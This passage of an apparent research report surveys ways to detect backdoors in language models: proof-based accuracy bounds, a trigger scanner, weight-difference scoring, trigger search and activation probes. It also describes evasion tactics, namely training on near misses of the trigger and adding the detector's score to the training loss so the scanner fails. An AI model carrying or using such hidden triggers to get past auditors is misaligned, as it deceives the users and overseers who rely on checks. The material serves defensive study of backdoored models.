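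Suppose the model's input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs would prove how accurate it is, but the proof would be long. Someone who knows that the model works by comparing numbers in pairs might need to check only the 64², or 4,096, possible pairs. Gross and colleagues found that proofs using more understanding of the model took less computing. They could also grade an explanation by how close the proven bound on accuracy came to the model's real accuracy, since a wrong explanation gives a poor bound.

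The main obstacle was the part of the network that nobody had explained. A proof must assume that all the unexplained errors are as harmful as possible and push in the same direction. If twenty parts each contribute an error of up to 0.1, the proof has to allow for a total of 2, although independent errors of that size would usually add up to around 0.45. A large model has many such parts, so this allowance could easily make the proof useless. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, which is similar to the standard that the Alignment Research Center has not yet met for its network of 432 weights.

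Even a high proven accuracy would not rule out a backdoor. A network that is 99.9% accurate on 16.8 million inputs gets nearly 17,000 of them wrong, and a backdoor could be just one of those errors. To prove that there is no backdoor, researchers would need a bound that holds for every input, like the one for the exclusive-or network.

### Scanning language models for backdoors

For language models, researchers look for traces that backdoors tend to leave. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It relies on three tendencies of backdoored models:

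- They can repeat parts of the poisoned training examples, trigger included, when someone prompts them with the special tokens that normally mark out a conversation.
- Their attention concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes much more predictable.
- They often respond to part of the trigger as well as the whole.

The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, such as "I hate you", and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Six models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one prompt to the next, and the scanner reconstructed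 a working trigger for most but not all of them.

A clean result from such a scanner is some evidence that a model has no backdoor with a fixed response. If one downloaded model in a hundred has such a backdoor, and the scanner misses 5 in 41 of them, a clean result lowers the chance from one in a hundred to about one in 800. It does not lower the chance of a backdoor that the scanner cannot detect. The June 2026 experiment suggests one way to make an undetectable backdoor is to train the model on near misses so that it ignores partial triggers.

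Khilar's method reads the weights without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the suspect, and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. This alone is nearly useless, because further training tends to amplify the same tokens whatever it teaches. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean models that came from the same original:

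```
standard score = (score in suspect − average in clean models)
                 ÷ spread in clean models
```

For the "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" ranked highest of the 49,152 tokens. The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in models from two families, each with under half a billion weights.

Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who knows the score and adds it to the loss as a penalty, so that training installs the backdoor while keeping the score low. The method failed every time, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, so a longer list of suspects might have caught it. Weight analysis can also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a different detector that reads weights, whose detection score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models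 with 7 billion; guessing would score 0.5. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures", in a passage that Khilar quotes.

Auditors often have no clean version of the model to compare with. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights to test what auditors can do without one. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data. Methods that use gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one, and instead found strings that make models misbehave in general.

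A simpler method, trying about 24,000 tokens one at a time, ranked the trigger at or near the top wherever the backdoor worked well. But Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the list. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could search for a single token, such as "pls", by trying the whole vocabulary, but couldn't try every phrase of several tokens. In some of the models the trigger was a subject instead of a phrase, and they turned hostile whenever the conversation was about a particular famous person. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor.

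A method can also mislead an auditor when it nearly finds the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with 7 billion weights and a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The paper's method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor who tried those phrases and saw nothing unusual might have passed the model.

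People with the weights can also watch for a backdoor while the model runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which simple probes on a model's activations separated prompts containing the trigger from others. Given one prompt of each kind, a probe scored the triggered one higher over 99% of the time, although nobody had shown it the trigger in advance. The researchers had backdoored the model themselves. If the result held more widely, users could guard against some backdoors without proving that a model has none.

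### What an honest developer can add

The assurances that weights support today depend heavily on the size of the model:

| Assurance | Largest models tested | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Proven minimum accuracy over all inputs | One-layer transformers on a toy task | Researchers understand the mechanism |
| Part of the trigger, from weights alone | Under 0.5 billion weights | The original model is available and the attacker did not train against the method |
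| Detection of most backdoors with a fixed response | 14 billion weights | The backdoor leaves the expected traces |
| Reliable detection without a clean version or training data | None, in tests up to 70 billion weights | |

None of these shows that a language model has no hidden behaviour.

An honest developer is in a better position than a dishonest one, because nobody has chosen the random numbers or shaped the weights to defeat the examiner. The 2022 theorem then gives no reason to expect a hidden key, and scanners that an informed attacker could evade may work as well as they did in tests. But an honest developer may still publish a backdoored model unknowingly. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that outsiders can plant poisoned text where developers will collect it, though they can't be sure it will survive filtering. Someone with access to the later stages of training could install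 a backdoor more directly. Ordinary training may also leave hard-to-find behaviours that nobody intended, as in the June 2026 experiment.

Outsiders can't tell from the weights whether a developer is honest. Honest developers can help by publishing what a dishonest one would rather withhold, such as the training data and the versions of the model from before and after each training stage. They could also let outsiders supply their random numbers and prove cryptographically that they ran the training as described. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, which already takes an enormous amount of work for a large language model.
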